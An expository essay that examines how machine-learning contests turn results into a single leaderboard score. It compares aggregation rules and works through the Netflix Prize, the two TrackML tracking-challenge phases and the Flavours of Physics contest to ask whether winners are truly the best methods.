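# Does a single leaderboard score pick the best machine-learning algorithms?

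## How a contest turns results into one number

A machine-learning contest is a public competition in which teams write programs for the same task and the organisers rank the programs by score. The task might be tracing particles through a detector or predicting how many stars a customer will give a film. Hundreds of teams may enter, sometimes thousands. Winners get prize money and, in many fields, the label "state of the art", which means later researchers have to beat their method. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025), whose authors nearly all work for the contest platform Kaggle, defines an AI competition by an objective evaluation function, a time limit and independent teams working in parallel. The evaluation function gives each entry a single number, which sets its place on the leaderboard. Whether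 the top entry is also the best depends on how the organisers calculate the score and what they want a winner for.

### Data, submissions and leaderboards

Organisers start with data for which they have the right answers. They publish one part, the training data, with its answers so that teams can fit their models. They withhold the answers to the rest, the test data. Each team runs its model on the test inputs and uploads the predictions, and a server compares these with the answers and returns a score. Sculley and colleagues describe a stricter version in which teams upload the program itself and the platform runs it on a machine without network access, so entrants never see the test inputs either.

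Most contests let a team submit many times, so a team that tries two hundred variants and keeps the highest scorers will keep some that were merely lucky on those particular examples. Organisers usually guard against this by splitting the test data in two. One part determines the public leaderboard, which entrants see during the contest, and the other determines the private leaderboard, which stays hidden until the end and decides the prizes. Pavão (2023), in *How to judge a competition*, calls the private part a "firewall" against leaderboard overfitting, where a team raises its score by fitting the particular data behind the public leaderboard and loses that gain on fresh data. Packt's guide to Kaggle warns entrants that their public position is only roughly indicative. Before the deadline, each team picks a few submissions, usually two, for the final evaluation.

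Some organisers go further and score entries against answers that do not exist yet. In CAFA 5, a contest on predicting protein functions, 1,625 teams submitted predictions for proteins whose functions no laboratory had determined, and the organisers waited months for the experiments. The organisers of the Konwinski Prize, for programs that repair software, froze the entries for three months and then tested them on problems that programmers had reported in the meantime. Organisers can also commit themselves to their test data in advance, as those of CodRep, a 2018 contest on locating the line to change in a piece of source code, did by posting an encrypted copy of the final test data before they computed the ranking.

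### Why a single number

Specialists normally examine an algorithm's performance in detail rather than reduce it to one score. In *The Tracking Machine Learning challenge*, Amrouche, Basara and colleagues (2019) point out that a physicist developing a particle-tracking program draws many histograms to see where it works and where it fails. They still ranked the entries to their own contest by one score, because Kaggle required it. There are good reasons for the requirement: a prize needs a winner, the rules have to fix how to choose one before anyone enters, and a server has to grade thousands of submissions without an expert looking on. Entrants also need a target to work towards.

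The drawback is that the target has to be something a computer can calculate easily. Often this is a proxy metric, a measure that stands in for the quality the organisers care about. When several measures, test conditions or costs matter, the organisers must combine them into a composite score using an aggregation rule. Pavão observes that the final order of methods is usually very sensitive to the choice of metric. It can be just as sensitive to the choice of aggregation rule.

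### Five ways to build the number

The commonest rule is a weighted sum. If an entry scores m₁ to mₖ on k measures, and the organisers give these the weights w₁ to wₖ, its composite score is

S = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ.

When the weights are equal and add up to 1, the weighted sum is the arithmetic mean. A high value on one measure makes up for a low value on another, at a fixed rate set by the weights.

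The geometric mean multiplies instead of adding:

G = (m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ)^(1/k).

Doubling one measure raises G by the same factor, whichever measure is doubled. An entry therefore gains most per point by improving its weakest measure, and a zero on any measure makes G zero. Organisers who want to rule out serious weaknesses can set a minimum for each measure, discard entries that miss any of them, and rank the rest by the mean.

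To calculate mean rank, the organisers rank the entries separately on each measure and average each entry's positions. The entry with the lowest average wins. Mean rank doesn't account for the size of the differences between scores.

Take three entries and two measures, with 1.00 as a perfect score on each:

| | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 1 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | |
| Measure 2 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.53 | |
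| Arithmetic mean | 0.675 | 0.660 | 0.665 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.592 | 0.660 | 0.651 | B |
| Arithmetic mean, minimum 0.4 on each measure | out | 0.660 | 0.665 | C |
| Mean rank | 2 | 2 | 2 | three-way tie |

The entries are the same in every row. A is a specialist, B performs evenly, and C falls between them. Organizers using any one of these rules would have announced its winner with equal confidence.

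The weights matter as much as the type of rule. In the weighted sum, A wins if measure 1 carries more than about 47.7 percent of the weight, and B wins below that, so lowering the weight from 50 to 47 percent changes the winner. C cannot win a weighted sum with any weights, although it is a sensible choice for a user who needs every score to be at least 0.4.

A weighted sum also needs measures on a common scale, and putting them there brings in another choice. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that do data-science tasks, uses min-max normalisation: on each task the best entry gets 1, the worst gets 0, and the others fall in between according to

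(value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

For the three entries above, this method ties A and B at 0.50, with C just behind. If a fourth team enters a program that scores zero on both measures, the minimum drops to zero, the normalised means become 0.77 for A, 0.83 for B and 0.80 for C, and B wins. Mean rank has a similar weakness. It ties the three original entries, but adding one with scores of 0.70 and 0.50, worse than C on both measures, puts C ahead. Voting theorists would call this a failure of "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Pavão describes several such desirable properties and explains, using a theorem about voting systems, that no rule has all of them. In the practical comparisons that Pavão cites, mean rank did fairly well on stability, which is a reason to use it despite this weakness.

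Other contests count wins in pairwise comparisons, and AlgoPerf, a contest in training neural networks, uses performance profiles, which record how often an entry comes within a given factor of the fastest. A 2003 feature-selection contest ranked its measures by priority instead of weighting them. It compared entries on error rate first, and considered how many input variables each entry used only when a statistical test found no significant difference in error rate.

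Even with a single measure, organisers must choose whether to combine results before or after ranking. *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (2019) distinguishes "aggregate-then-rank", where organisers average each entry's results over all test cases and then rank the averages, from "rank-then-aggregate", where they rank the entries on every test case and then combine the ranks. A very poor result on one case can greatly lower an entry's final position under the first method, but under the second it counts as no worse than last place on that case.

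The fifth way to build a composite score is easy to miss, because the weights sit inside what looks like one plain metric. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, gives a class of examples as much weight as it has members, so a program can ignore a rare disease and still score well. CodRep's error score is a nice example of how far a formula can drift from its purpose. For each task it took

tanh(|correct line − predicted line|),

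where tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1, and it averaged the results. *The CodRep Machine Learning on Source Code Competition* (2018) gives as one design aim that an almost-perfect prediction should incur only a small penalty. But tanh(1) is 0.76. A program that always missed by a single line would have scored worse than one that was exactly right 30 percent of the time and hopelessly wrong otherwise, at 0.70.

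Running time can also affect the score implicitly. Pavão describes contests that score entries by the area under a learning curve, which plots performance against time. If two programs reach the same final performance, the faster one wins. The size of its advantage depends on whether the organisers use a linear or logarithmic scale for time, and a logarithmic scale favours a fast start.

### What "best" can mean

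People who say that a contest found the best algorithm may mean any of three things, and an entry can be best in one sense but not the others. They may mean that the winner would come first again on new data of the same kind, which the private leaderboard tests fairly directly if it has enough examples. They may mean that experts would choose the same entry after a fuller assessment, using their histograms and separate results for each task, subgroup or range of inputs. Only an analysis after the contest can show that. Or they may mean that the winner is the best one to use in practice, which also depends on cost, speed, upkeep and the system's actual purpose.

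Claims about the ranking also differ in strength. The strongest is that it identifies the best entry. A weaker claim is that it puts the leading entries in roughly the right order, and a still weaker one is that it separates strong entries from weak ones. When the top entries are nearly equal, a contest may separate strong entries from weak ones very well but identify the best one hardly better than chance.

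Researchers often compare two rankings of the same entries, say the official one and one by another metric, with Kendall's tau. Take every pair of entries, and count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (D). With n entries and no ties,

tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. It weights all pairs equally, regardless of position, so it can't be used to distinguish the three claims. Ten entries form 45 pairs. Swapping first and second place gives a tau of 0.96, and so does swapping ninth and tenth. If the last entry jumps to first place and the others keep their order, tau is 0.60. If the top five reverse their order and the bottom five stay put, tau falls to 0.56, even though the same entries remain in the top half. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018) warn in *Is the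 winner really the best?*, a study of medical imaging contests, that critical changes in a ranking can occur even when tau is as high as 0.85. A single tau is therefore weak evidence about the winner, and readers also need to know how the top places changed.

### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered one million dollars to whoever could beat its recommendation system, Cinematch, by 10 percent. The contest is the best-known case of a sponsor not using the winning system. According to course notes from the University of Edinburgh, it introduced the leaderboard design and submission limits that Kaggle later adopted in much the same form.

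In *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, Sill (2010) describes the Netflix contest as a member of one of the two teams that tied for the best score. Entrants received more than 100 million ratings of 17,770 titles by 480,189 customers and had to predict 2.8 million more. Netflix split those 2.8 million at random into a "quiz" set for the public leaderboard and a "test" set for the prize, without revealing which ratings were in each. It scored predictions by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual stars. Each team could submit once a day.

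After almost three years, Sill's team, The Ensemble, finished first on the public leaderboard with 0.8553, against 0.8554 for BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos. Both scored 0.8567 on the test set, and BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the tie because it had submitted 20 minutes earlier. Sill had worried that months of quiz-set feedback amounted to "teaching to the test". The two teams' scores were 0.0013 and 0.0014 worse on the test set, but Cinematch, which nobody had tuned against the quiz set, was also 0.0011 worse. Most of the drop therefore probably came from slightly harder data. The ranking was sound evidence that both teams predicted ratings far better than Cinematch, but it didn't show that either team was better than the other.

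*Big & Personal* (Amatriain, 2013), written while Amatriain worked at Netflix, describes what the company did next. In 2007 a team had won an interim prize with a combination of 107 algorithms that was 8.43 percent better than Cinematch. Netflix took the two strongest, matrix factorization and restricted Boltzmann machines, which had errors of 0.8914 and 0.8990 on their own. A simple blend of the two had an error of 0.88, about three quarters of the way to the million-dollar target. Engineers had to adapt both to handle more than 5 billion ratings, with new ones arriving all the time, before Netflix put them into production.

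Netflix did not put the final winning blend, which combined hundreds of models, into use. It evaluated some of the blend's new methods and concluded that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering effort. By then the company was also moving away from pure rating prediction. Amatriain calls RMSE a "proxy question", chosen because it was easier to evaluate than the quality of recommendations. A member looking for something to watch sees a short list, and the titles at the top need to be appealing, varied and fresh. A more accurate prediction for a film that Netflix would never have recommended to that member lowers the RMSE without changing the list.

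Sill gives a more positive account, in which Netflix did add many of the winning techniques to Cinematch and customer loyalty rose. Both accounts can be true, since a company can adopt parts of a blend without adopting the whole. The contest worked as a search for ideas, and the score helped identify the right ones early on. But the score was a poor guide to which complete system to install, because RMSE did not penalize complexity and teams had every reason to add another model to reduce the error by another 0.0001.

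### Four ways a ranking can mislead

The Netflix score accurately measured how well algorithms predicted ratings, but it was a poor proxy for what Netflix wanted, and more data would not have fixed that. A proxy can also hide large errors on particular items. *Netflix Prize* (2009), a blog post by someone who downloaded the winning predictions, plotted the remaining error for each film. Ratings for the comedy *Napoleon Dynamite* were notoriously hard to predict, and the error was still 1.19 stars, the highest of any film with more than 50,000 ratings. Errors on films with only a handful of ratings could have been even larger with almost no effect on the total score.

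Arbitrary weights are harder to spot, because any formula looks deliberate once it is in the rules. Maier-Hein and colleagues reviewed 150 biomedical imaging contests, comprising 549 tasks, and found no justification for the metrics in 77 percent of the tasks. Contests that merged several metrics used ten different methods to compute the final rank. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) adds that in contests for industrial AI agents, the ranking can depend on implementation details that entrants cannot see. The remedy is to recompute the ranking under other reasonable weights and see whether the same entry wins. This is one test of rank stability, or how little a ranking changes when test cases, metrics, weights or entrants change.

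Chance can decide who wins a prize. In the Global Wheat Detection challenge on Kaggle, where the top three shared $15,000, the scores for third and fourth place differed by 0.0001. Larger test sets reduce the role of chance, and Pavão cites a rule of thumb that the number of test examples should be 100 divided by the error rate of the best classifier. If that classifier is wrong 2 percent of the time, the test set needs 5,000 examples. In Pavão's own experiment with entries from the AutoDL contest, rankings were unstable below 1,000 test examples and mostly stable by 10,000. Analysts can estimate how much chance affects a ranking by bootstrapping, or re-ranking the entries on random resamples of the test data.

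Chance has a larger effect when a contest has more entries. If 100 equally good entries each carry an independent random error, the luckiest will on average score about 2.5 standard deviations above its true level. With 1,000 entries, it will score about 3.2 above. Pavão calls this "organizer overfitting" and notes the paradox that a contest's success in attracting entrants increases the risk of choosing the wrong winner. Pavão suggests limiting the final round to entries that beat a baseline, a simple reference method supplied by the organisers.

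Optimisation against the score differs from luck because entrants find something in the test that the organisers did not mean to reward, though they need not cheat to do so. Sculley and colleagues describe a contest on detecting signals from extraterrestrial intelligence in which the organisers had processed the files in order of their class and left the timestamps on, so competitors could get the answers without analysing any signal. Repeated scoring also leaks information, because entrants can learn a little about tasks they have never seen from each score they receive. *The Ladder* (2015) set out to block faster attacks of this kind on public leaderboards. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, whose organisers had by 2024 reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks and acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

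## TrackML 2018: an accuracy score checked against physicists' measures

After the Tracking Machine Learning challenge, or TrackML, the organisers checked whether the entries with the best scores were also the best by physicists' usual measures. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin (2020), who both helped to run TrackML, describe every such contest in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* as a bet by the organisers that the same entries will be best on both. TrackML's first phase ran on Kaggle from May to August 2018, drew 656 teams and ranked them on accuracy alone. The organisers left speed for a second phase.

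### Joining the dots

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, collides protons at very high energy, and each collision produces many new particles. Layers of silicon sensors around the collision point record a position in space wherever a charged particle passes through. They don't record which particle it was, so software has to work out which points came from the same particle. Physicists call the points from one particle a track. TrackML's simulated collisions had about 100,000 points from about 10,000 particles. A particle left 12 points on average, with a range of 4 to 20.

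A magnetic field bends the particles' paths, so each particle follows roughly a helix that starts near the centre of the detector. The points on a track lie far apart on successive layers, with points from thousands of other particles in between, so nobody could join them by eye. The helices are also slightly distorted, and a sensor layer sometimes misses a particle or registers it twice. Physicists already had good software for reconstructing the tracks, but its running time rises steeply as collisions become more crowded. A planned upgrade of the collider will make them much more crowded, so the organisers hoped outsiders would bring new methods.

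Entrants trained their programs on thousands of collisions with the answers supplied. They then uploaded a file that gave a track number to every point in 125 test collisions. They did not have to calculate each particle's momentum or point of origin, which physicists derive from finished tracks by standard methods.

### How the score works

Physicists judge tracking software on several measures, which Kiehn, Amrouche and colleagues, in *The TrackML high-energy physics tracking challenge on Kaggle*, list. Efficiency is the share of real particles that the software finds. The fake rate is the share of its tracks that correspond to no real particle. Physicists also want to know how precisely the tracks give momentum and point of origin. For the contest, the organisers replaced all of these with one number, calculated in four steps:

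1. For each proposed track with at least four points, find the particle that contributed the most points. This is the track's majority particle.
2. Calculate two shares. Track purity is the share of the track's points that come from the majority particle, and particle purity is the share of that particle's points that are on the track.
3. Count the track as good if both purities are above 50 percent. Otherwise it earns nothing.
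4. For each good track, add up the weights of the points that really belong to its majority particle.

The weights in each collision add up to 1, and the final score is the average over N collisions:

S = (1/N) × Σ(collisions) Σ(good tracks) Σ(correct points) wᵢ.

Suppose a particle leaves 12 points and a program proposes a track of 10 points, 8 of them from that particle. Track purity is 80 percent and particle purity is 67 percent, so the track is good and earns the weights of those 8 points. If the program instead splits the 12 points into two tracks of 6, each has a track purity of 100 percent but a particle purity of exactly 50 percent, and neither earns anything. The two thresholds ensure that no particle counts twice. The score has no separate penalty for wrong points because every point must go on exactly one track, so a point on the wrong track is already missing from the right one.

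Amrouche and colleagues rejected the Rand index, a common way to compare two groupings, because it can give a nearly perfect score to a program that finds no tracks. The index counts the pairs of points that both groupings put together or both keep apart. With 100,000 points there are about 5 billion pairs, and if each of 10,000 particles leaves 10 points, only 450,000 of those pairs belong together. A program that put every point on its own track would therefore agree with the truth on more than 99.99 percent of pairs.

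The weight of a point is the product of two factors. One depends on the particle's transverse momentum, its momentum at right angles to the beam. According to slides by the organiser Salzburger (2019), *Tracking Machine Learning Challenge Summary from Phase 1 & Phase 2*, this factor rises from 0.2 at 0.5 GeV (gigaelectronvolts) to 1.0 at 3 GeV. Fast particles, whose paths are almost straight, are more likely to come from an interesting process, but they are rare, and without the weights the many slow particles would have dominated the score.

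The other factor depends on the point's position along the track and is highest at the two ends. The first point matters most for tracing a particle back to its origin. The last ones matter for momentum, because physicists measure momentum from how much the path curves, and the curve is easier to measure over a longer stretch. Points from electronic noise and particles that left three points or fewer have a weight of zero.

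### Whether chance decided the order

The winning team, Top Quarks, scored 0.921, ahead of outrunner with 0.903 and Sergey Gorbunov with 0.893. These leaders were much further apart than the Netflix finalists. Only nine teams scored above 0.8, according to *The TrackML particle tracking challenge* (Emeliyanov, 2019), a seminar by the physicist who finished fourth. The sample program that the organisers gave to entrants scored about 0.2.

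The organisers had secretly divided the 125 test collisions into 36 for the public leaderboard and 89 for the private one. The first 19 places were the same on both. In a 2014 Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, by contrast, the team that led the public leaderboard fell to eighth on the private one. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin recount that the team had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score.

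Amrouche and colleagues also tested the gaps between entries with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two entries collision by collision. This pairing matters because a collision that is hard for one entry may be hard for the other too. The analyst ranks the differences between the two scores on each collision by size, ignoring their sign, then adds up the ranks of the collisions each entry won. With 36 collisions, the ranks total 666, so two equally good entries should get about 333 each. The p-value is the probability that equally good entries would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. If one entry wins all 36 collisions, the p-value is about 3 in 100 billion.

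For almost every pair of leading entries, p was below one in a million. The exceptions were 0.000003 for ranks 10 and 11, 0.00003 for ranks 7 and 9, 0.03 for ranks 7 and 8, and 0.08 for ranks 8 and 9. Amrouche and colleagues conclude that statistical fluctuations could not have changed the final ranking. That is convincing for the prizewinners but too strong for ranks 8 and 9, since 0.08 misses even the customary threshold of 0.05. The 0.03 for ranks 7 and 8 is not overwhelming either when an analyst compares many pairs. The private collisions put these three entries in the same order, which is some reassurance. But the organisers ran the test only on the 36 public collisions. The 89 private ones would have made a better test, because there were more of them and entrants had not been able to tune against them.

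The test also accounts only for the chance of which collisions ended up in the test set. These all came from one simulation of one detector and were built around the same process, the production of a pair of top quarks. A different process or detector might have favoured different programs.

### The physicists' check

To check whether the score had picked the right programs, the organisers compared the leading submissions with the truth, point by point. They calculated efficiency separately for different ranges of momentum, direction and point of origin, much as physicists do with their histograms. This analysis covered the 13 leading entries, those at ranks 20, 50 and 100, and the sample program.

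A good tracking program should find particles about equally well in every direction and over a wide range of momentum. Amrouche and colleagues found that higher-ranked entries had higher and flatter efficiency curves, and the best reached 99 percent over much of the range. Salzburger wrote in a slide presentation, "Efficiency correlates very strongly with score". The evidence is a set of plotted curves rather than a rank correlation, but the curves differ clearly between ranks 1, 20, 50 and 100.

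One exception was the entry at rank 100, by Diogo Ferreira of the University of Lisbon, which had the highest efficiency for particles that started far from the beam. Such particles appear when another particle decays in flight or hits the material of the detector. Ferreira's program stored the sequences of sensor modules that particles had crossed in the training data, together with the average positions of their points, and looked for the same sequences in new collisions. It confused particles near the beam, where many take almost the same route, but there are so few particles farther out that a stored route usually identified the right points. Finding these particles added very little to the score, because they are a small minority and mostly slow, and slow particles had less weight.

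According to Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin, the organisers found this strength somewhat by accident. They named Ferreira's entry as their own pick, and the jury gave prizes to the entries ranked 7th, 9th and 12th for their unusual methods. Ferreira's entry scored far below the winner, and its strength was visible only in the breakdown.

The organisers measured the angle between each particle and its nearest neighbour, and found that every algorithm was less efficient when that angle was small. The drop depended on whether the two particles had the same electric charge, because opposite charges bend apart in the magnetic field. Even Top Quarks lost some efficiency on close pairs, as does the software that physicists use now. The score did not target this weakness, which matters because some of the processes that interest physicists most produce tight bundles of nearly parallel particles.

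Efficiency also dipped for the fastest particles, those above about 8 GeV. Amrouche and colleagues point out in their paper on the second phase, where the dip was more pronounced, that it was already visible in the first. The tracks of these particles are almost straight and ought to be easy to find. Such particles can be of great interest, but they make up less than one in a thousand. Even if each counted five times as much as one of the slowest particles, they could contribute only about half a percent of the score. Top Quarks led by almost two percentage points, so it could have missed them all and still won.

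### How much agreement was built in

Amrouche and colleagues conclude that the single score effectively selected the best algorithms from the physicists' point of view. But their check reused the score's definition of a good track, so it was not fully independent of the score. They counted a particle as found if its track had both purities above 50 percent. Their efficiency measure dropped the score's weights and excluded particles from later decays and collisions, but otherwise counted the same successes. An entry with a clearly higher score was therefore almost certain to have a higher average efficiency, so the higher efficiency curves of the better-ranked entries are weak evidence for the score.

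The fact that they were flatter is better evidence, because an entry could have earned its points where particles are plentiful and failed elsewhere. But a high score leaves little room for large failures. Top Quarks lost about 8 percent of the total weight, so it can't have missed most of the particles in any range that carried much more than that. An entry with a high score could have serious weaknesses only where the score gave little weight, which includes the particles from far out and the very fast ones.

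The 50 percent thresholds are also lenient. Suppose a track contains 7 of the 12 points from the particle in the earlier example, plus 6 points from elsewhere. The particle counts as found in the efficiency check, because the track has 58 percent of the particle's points and those make up 54 percent of the track. Yet a physicist who fitted a path through all 13 points could get a badly wrong momentum. The accuracy score is a better guide to quality in this respect, because it gives the track credit for the weight of only 7 of the 12 points. The two measures can also differ on close rivals. In the second phase, two entries had nearly equal accuracy, but one found more of the particles and left more points off each track.

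The fake rate got less attention than efficiency. Points that a program can't place still need a track number, and many entrants put them all on one huge "garbage" track. An entrant could have scattered the same points over thousands of small false tracks and scored exactly the same, but a physicist would then have had to deal with thousands of particles that never existed. The organisers sorted each entry's tracks by purity, and for most entries the share of good tracks closely followed the efficiency. The entry at rank 20 was an exception, because an excellent share of the tracks it proposed were good. Emeliyanov, who compared scores with track quality in a similar way, names the entry at rank 12 as an exception. A physicist who cared most about avoiding false tracks might have ranked the entries below the leaders differently.

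The largest gap in the check is that it leaves out the measurements tracks are used for. Physicists normally derive each particle's momentum and origin from its track and compare them with the true values. Amrouche and colleagues were still working on that study and did not report it. The organisers had given extra weight to the first and last points of each track as a proxy for the precision of these measurements, and they argued from experience that better grouping of points leads directly to better measurements. That is plausible, but it was the part of the score that most needed testing. In the winning entry, up to 80 percent of the points in some places on the detector's outermost layer were not on any good track. Some of these must have been noise or come from particles whose tracks were too short to count, but others would have been the last points of real tracks, which help determine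 the momentum.

The check supports the claim that the score separated strong entries from weak ones, and that Top Quarks was the best at finding ordinary particles. It doesn't show that Top Quarks' tracks would have given the best measurements. A high rank also didn't prove practical value, because the second-place program needed about a day per collision.

### Flavours of Physics: passing the checks without the physics

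In 2015, physicists from LHCb, another experiment at the collider, ran a Kaggle contest called "Flavours of Physics" that was less successful. It lasted three months, attracted 673 teams and offered $15,000 in prizes. Entrants had to pick out collisions in which a tau, a heavy relative of the electron, decays into three muons. The standard theory of particle physics practically rules this decay out, so finding it would be a major discovery.

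Nobody had seen the decay, so the organisers had to simulate examples of it, while the background examples came from real data. A program could therefore score well by learning to recognise flaws in the simulation. The score was a weighted area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a program ranks signal above background. Likhomanenko, Chrząszcz and colleagues, in their contest summary *"Flavours of Physics" challenge*, call it a proxy for the statistical significance of a discovery, which is difficult to estimate.

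To keep the entries physically sensible, the organisers required each submission to pass two checks before it was scored. The first used real and simulated examples of a well-known decay. A program had to give similar outputs on both sets, with the largest gap between their cumulative distributions below 0.09. The second required the outputs to be almost independent of the particle's reconstructed mass, since a program that favours one mass can create a false peak that looks like a signal.

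In *Classification with a control channel*, Louppe and Head explained why the first check was not enough. The well-known decay looks different from the one entrants were searching for, so a program can behave properly on the well-known decay and still exploit the simulation on the other. This can happen even when nobody intends to cheat. In an artificial example, they generated 2,000 small random classifiers and kept the one with the best test score among those that passed the check. Its apparent area under the curve was 0.986, but it scored only 0.91 on real signal. They also submitted an entry outside the competition to demonstrate the problem, and it led the leaderboard for about a month.

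Several official entries also exploited the rules. The top teams scored a perfect 1.0, and Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin say the teams did this by bypassing the checks, which left unwanted properties in the selection of collisions. Likhomanenko and colleagues list the first- and third-placed entries among those that used a trick on the metric. More test data would not have exposed these entries, because the same trick would have worked on fresh data of the same kind.

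The organisers had foreseen something like this and set aside separate prizes for the models most useful to LHCb. Chrząszcz (2015), one of the organisers, told a conference that December in *Physics Prize Flavours of Physics Challange* that "not all solutions can be reimported" into high-energy physics. Members of the experiment reviewed the top 20 solutions and found several physically sound. Vicens Gaitan won one of the two physics prizes for a simple remedy, which was to add a few simulated examples of the well-known decay to the training data and label them as background. A program trained on this mixture gains much less from recognising simulated data, because some of it now counts as background.

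TrackML's organisers avoided this problem by simulating all the data, so entrants had no difference between real and simulated data to exploit. As a result, the ranking can't show how the programs would perform in a real detector, which Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin treat as an open question. The organisers also tested their score beforehand. Likhomanenko and colleagues had urged future organisers to test the metric, and then to test it again. Ustyuzhanin, who worked on both contests, and the rest of the TrackML team held a small trial in 2017 with two-dimensional collisions of 20 tracks each. They went ahead with the full contest only after finding that the same score picked out the best algorithms in the trial.

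## TrackML 2018-2019: accuracy and speed in one formula

The second phase of TrackML, called the throughput phase, ranked programs on accuracy and speed together. It ran from September 2018 to March 2019. The organisers used CodaLab, a platform for scientific contests, because Kaggle could not yet time programs under controlled conditions. The contest page, CodaLab's *TrackML Throughput Phase* (2018), lists a reward of $15,000.

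Speed matters to physicists because they have so much data, which Amrouche and colleagues put at 10 to 100 billion collisions a year. When they designed the contest, the best software took about 10 seconds per collision on one processor core, so processing a year's collisions would take between 3,000 and 32,000 cores running all year.

### The formula

If S is a program's accuracy, from 0 to 1, and t is its average time per collision in seconds, its score is

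√( ln(1 + 600/t) × (S − 0.5)² ).

Accuracy means nearly the same as in the first phase. The one change is that the organisers stopped counting particles that start away from the beam. For any program with more than 50 percent accuracy the square and the square root cancel, which leaves

(S − 0.5) × √ln(1 + 600/t).

So the score rises in direct proportion to accuracy above 50 percent, and much more slowly with speed.

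A program got zero if its accuracy was below 50 percent or it took more than 600 seconds per collision. The accuracy floor was meant to exclude very fast programs that were too inaccurate for physics. It had to be a separate rule because the formula squared the difference between accuracy and 50 percent, so falling below 50 percent counted the same as exceeding it by the same amount. Without the floor, a program with 10 percent accuracy and a time of 0.56 seconds per collision would have scored 1.06 and taken third place.

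The time limit kept slow programs from tying up the contest's two machines. It cuts off scores much more abruptly than the accuracy floor does. The score falls smoothly to zero as accuracy drops towards 50 percent, but a program with 90 percent accuracy scores 0.33 at 600 seconds and zero at 601.

The formula uses a logarithm because running times vary widely. The organisers had polled entrants in the first phase, who reported times from 100 seconds to a full day. If the score had been proportional to speed, speed would have almost entirely determined the results, because halving the time would have doubled the score, whereas improving accuracy from 90 percent to 100 percent would have raised it by only a quarter.

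### How the organisers measured time

In the second phase, entrants uploaded their programs instead of their answers, and CodaLab ran each program on two processor cores with 4 gigabytes of memory. The measured time covered only the entrant's own code and excluded reading and writing files. Each program had to process one collision within 600 seconds before it ran on the 50 collisions used for the public leaderboard.

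In trials before the contest, the organisers could reproduce a program's time to within 2 percent. They still warned entrants that this variation might affect the ranking, and after the deadline they ran the final submissions ten times on a private set of collisions. This precaution was hardly necessary for the top places, because a 2 percent error in the winner's time changes its score by less than 0.002, and the winner led by much more than that.

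### What a second was worth

Seven entrants got a score above zero. The scores on the public leaderboard follow directly from their accuracies and times:

| Entrant | Accuracy | Seconds per collision | (S − 0.5) × √ln(1 + 600/t) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Gorbunov | 94.4% | 0.56 | 0.444 × 2.642 | 1.17 |
| Dmitry Emeliyanov | 94.4% | 1.11 | 0.444 × 2.509 | 1.11 |
| Marcel Kunze | 92.8% | 7.28 | 0.428 × 2.103 | 0.90 |
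| cubus | 89.5% | 13.5 | 0.395 × 1.954 | 0.77 |
| Taka | 87.5% | 53.4 | 0.375 × 1.583 | 0.59 |
| Vicennial | 81.5% | 25.4 | 0.315 × 1.790 | 0.56 |
| Sharad | 67.4% | 38.0 | 0.174 × 1.680 | 0.29 |

Gorbunov and Emeliyanov were equally accurate, and Gorbunov won by being twice as fast. To make up for the slower speed, Emeliyanov would have needed about 96.7 percent accuracy, 2.3 percentage points more. Even a perfectly accurate program would have lost to Gorbunov's if it had taken more than about 2.5 seconds per collision.

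The value of extra speed depends on how fast a program already is. For a program with 90 percent accuracy, halving the time is worth as much as the following gains in accuracy:

| Change in time per collision | Equivalent gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 600 s to 300 s | 10.4 points |
| 100 s to 50 s | 5.9 points |
| 10 s to 5 s | 3.2 points |
| 1 s to 0.5 s | 2.1 points |

Whether that scale is sensible depends on what the physicists are short of. Each halving of the running time also halves the number of processors they need, which is an argument for rewarding every halving equally. But the first halving saves 300 seconds per collision and the last saves half a second, so there is also a case for rewarding later halvings less. The organisers designed the formula around a target of 10 seconds, and they judged that it also worked well for the programs that ran in about a second or less.

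They also expected a factor of two in speed to matter little. A program that used only one of the two cores would lose about half its speed, which Amrouche and colleagues call a small handicap because of the logarithm in the formula. But Gorbunov's winning program used both cores, and at half the speed it would have scored 1.113 and finished second, just behind Emeliyanov's 1.114.

The final test narrowed the gap a little but didn't change the order. According to Rousseau's slides for the contest's closing workshop at CERN (*Introduction*, 2019), Gorbunov's program was 94.3 percent accurate and took 0.60 seconds on the private collisions, for a score of 1.16. Emeliyanov's was 94.4 percent accurate and took 1.00 seconds, for a score of 1.12. These times differ from the public ones by 7 and 10 percent, more than the 2 percent from the trials, perhaps because the collisions were different.

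The details of the formula made no difference to most of the table. On the public figures, the first four entrants come in the same order by accuracy and by time, apart from the tie in accuracy at the top, so any formula that rewards both would have ranked them the same way. Vlimant, Innocente and colleagues (2019) remark on this coincidence in *TrackML*, another set of slides by the organisers. Fifth and sixth place did depend on the formula. Without the square root over the logarithm, Vicennial's faster program would have overtaken Taka's more accurate one.

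Gorbunov had not tuned the program to the official score. The program searches each collision 60 times, starting with fast, nearly straight tracks and removing their points before it looks for harder ones. Gorbunov lacked the computing power to adjust its tens of thousands of settings together, so each search had its own target, a compromise between finding many tracks and finding clean ones. Gorbunov monitored the running time by hand and made only four submissions to the contest, so the program is unlikely to have won by exploiting a quirk of the formula or of the public test data.

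### Checking the order again

The organisers worried that, with speed so strongly rewarded, the score might no longer reflect good physics, so they repeated their first-phase analysis of efficiency, the share of particles that a program finds. As before, higher-ranked programs mostly had higher efficiency, and the curves for the seven programs were clearly separate.

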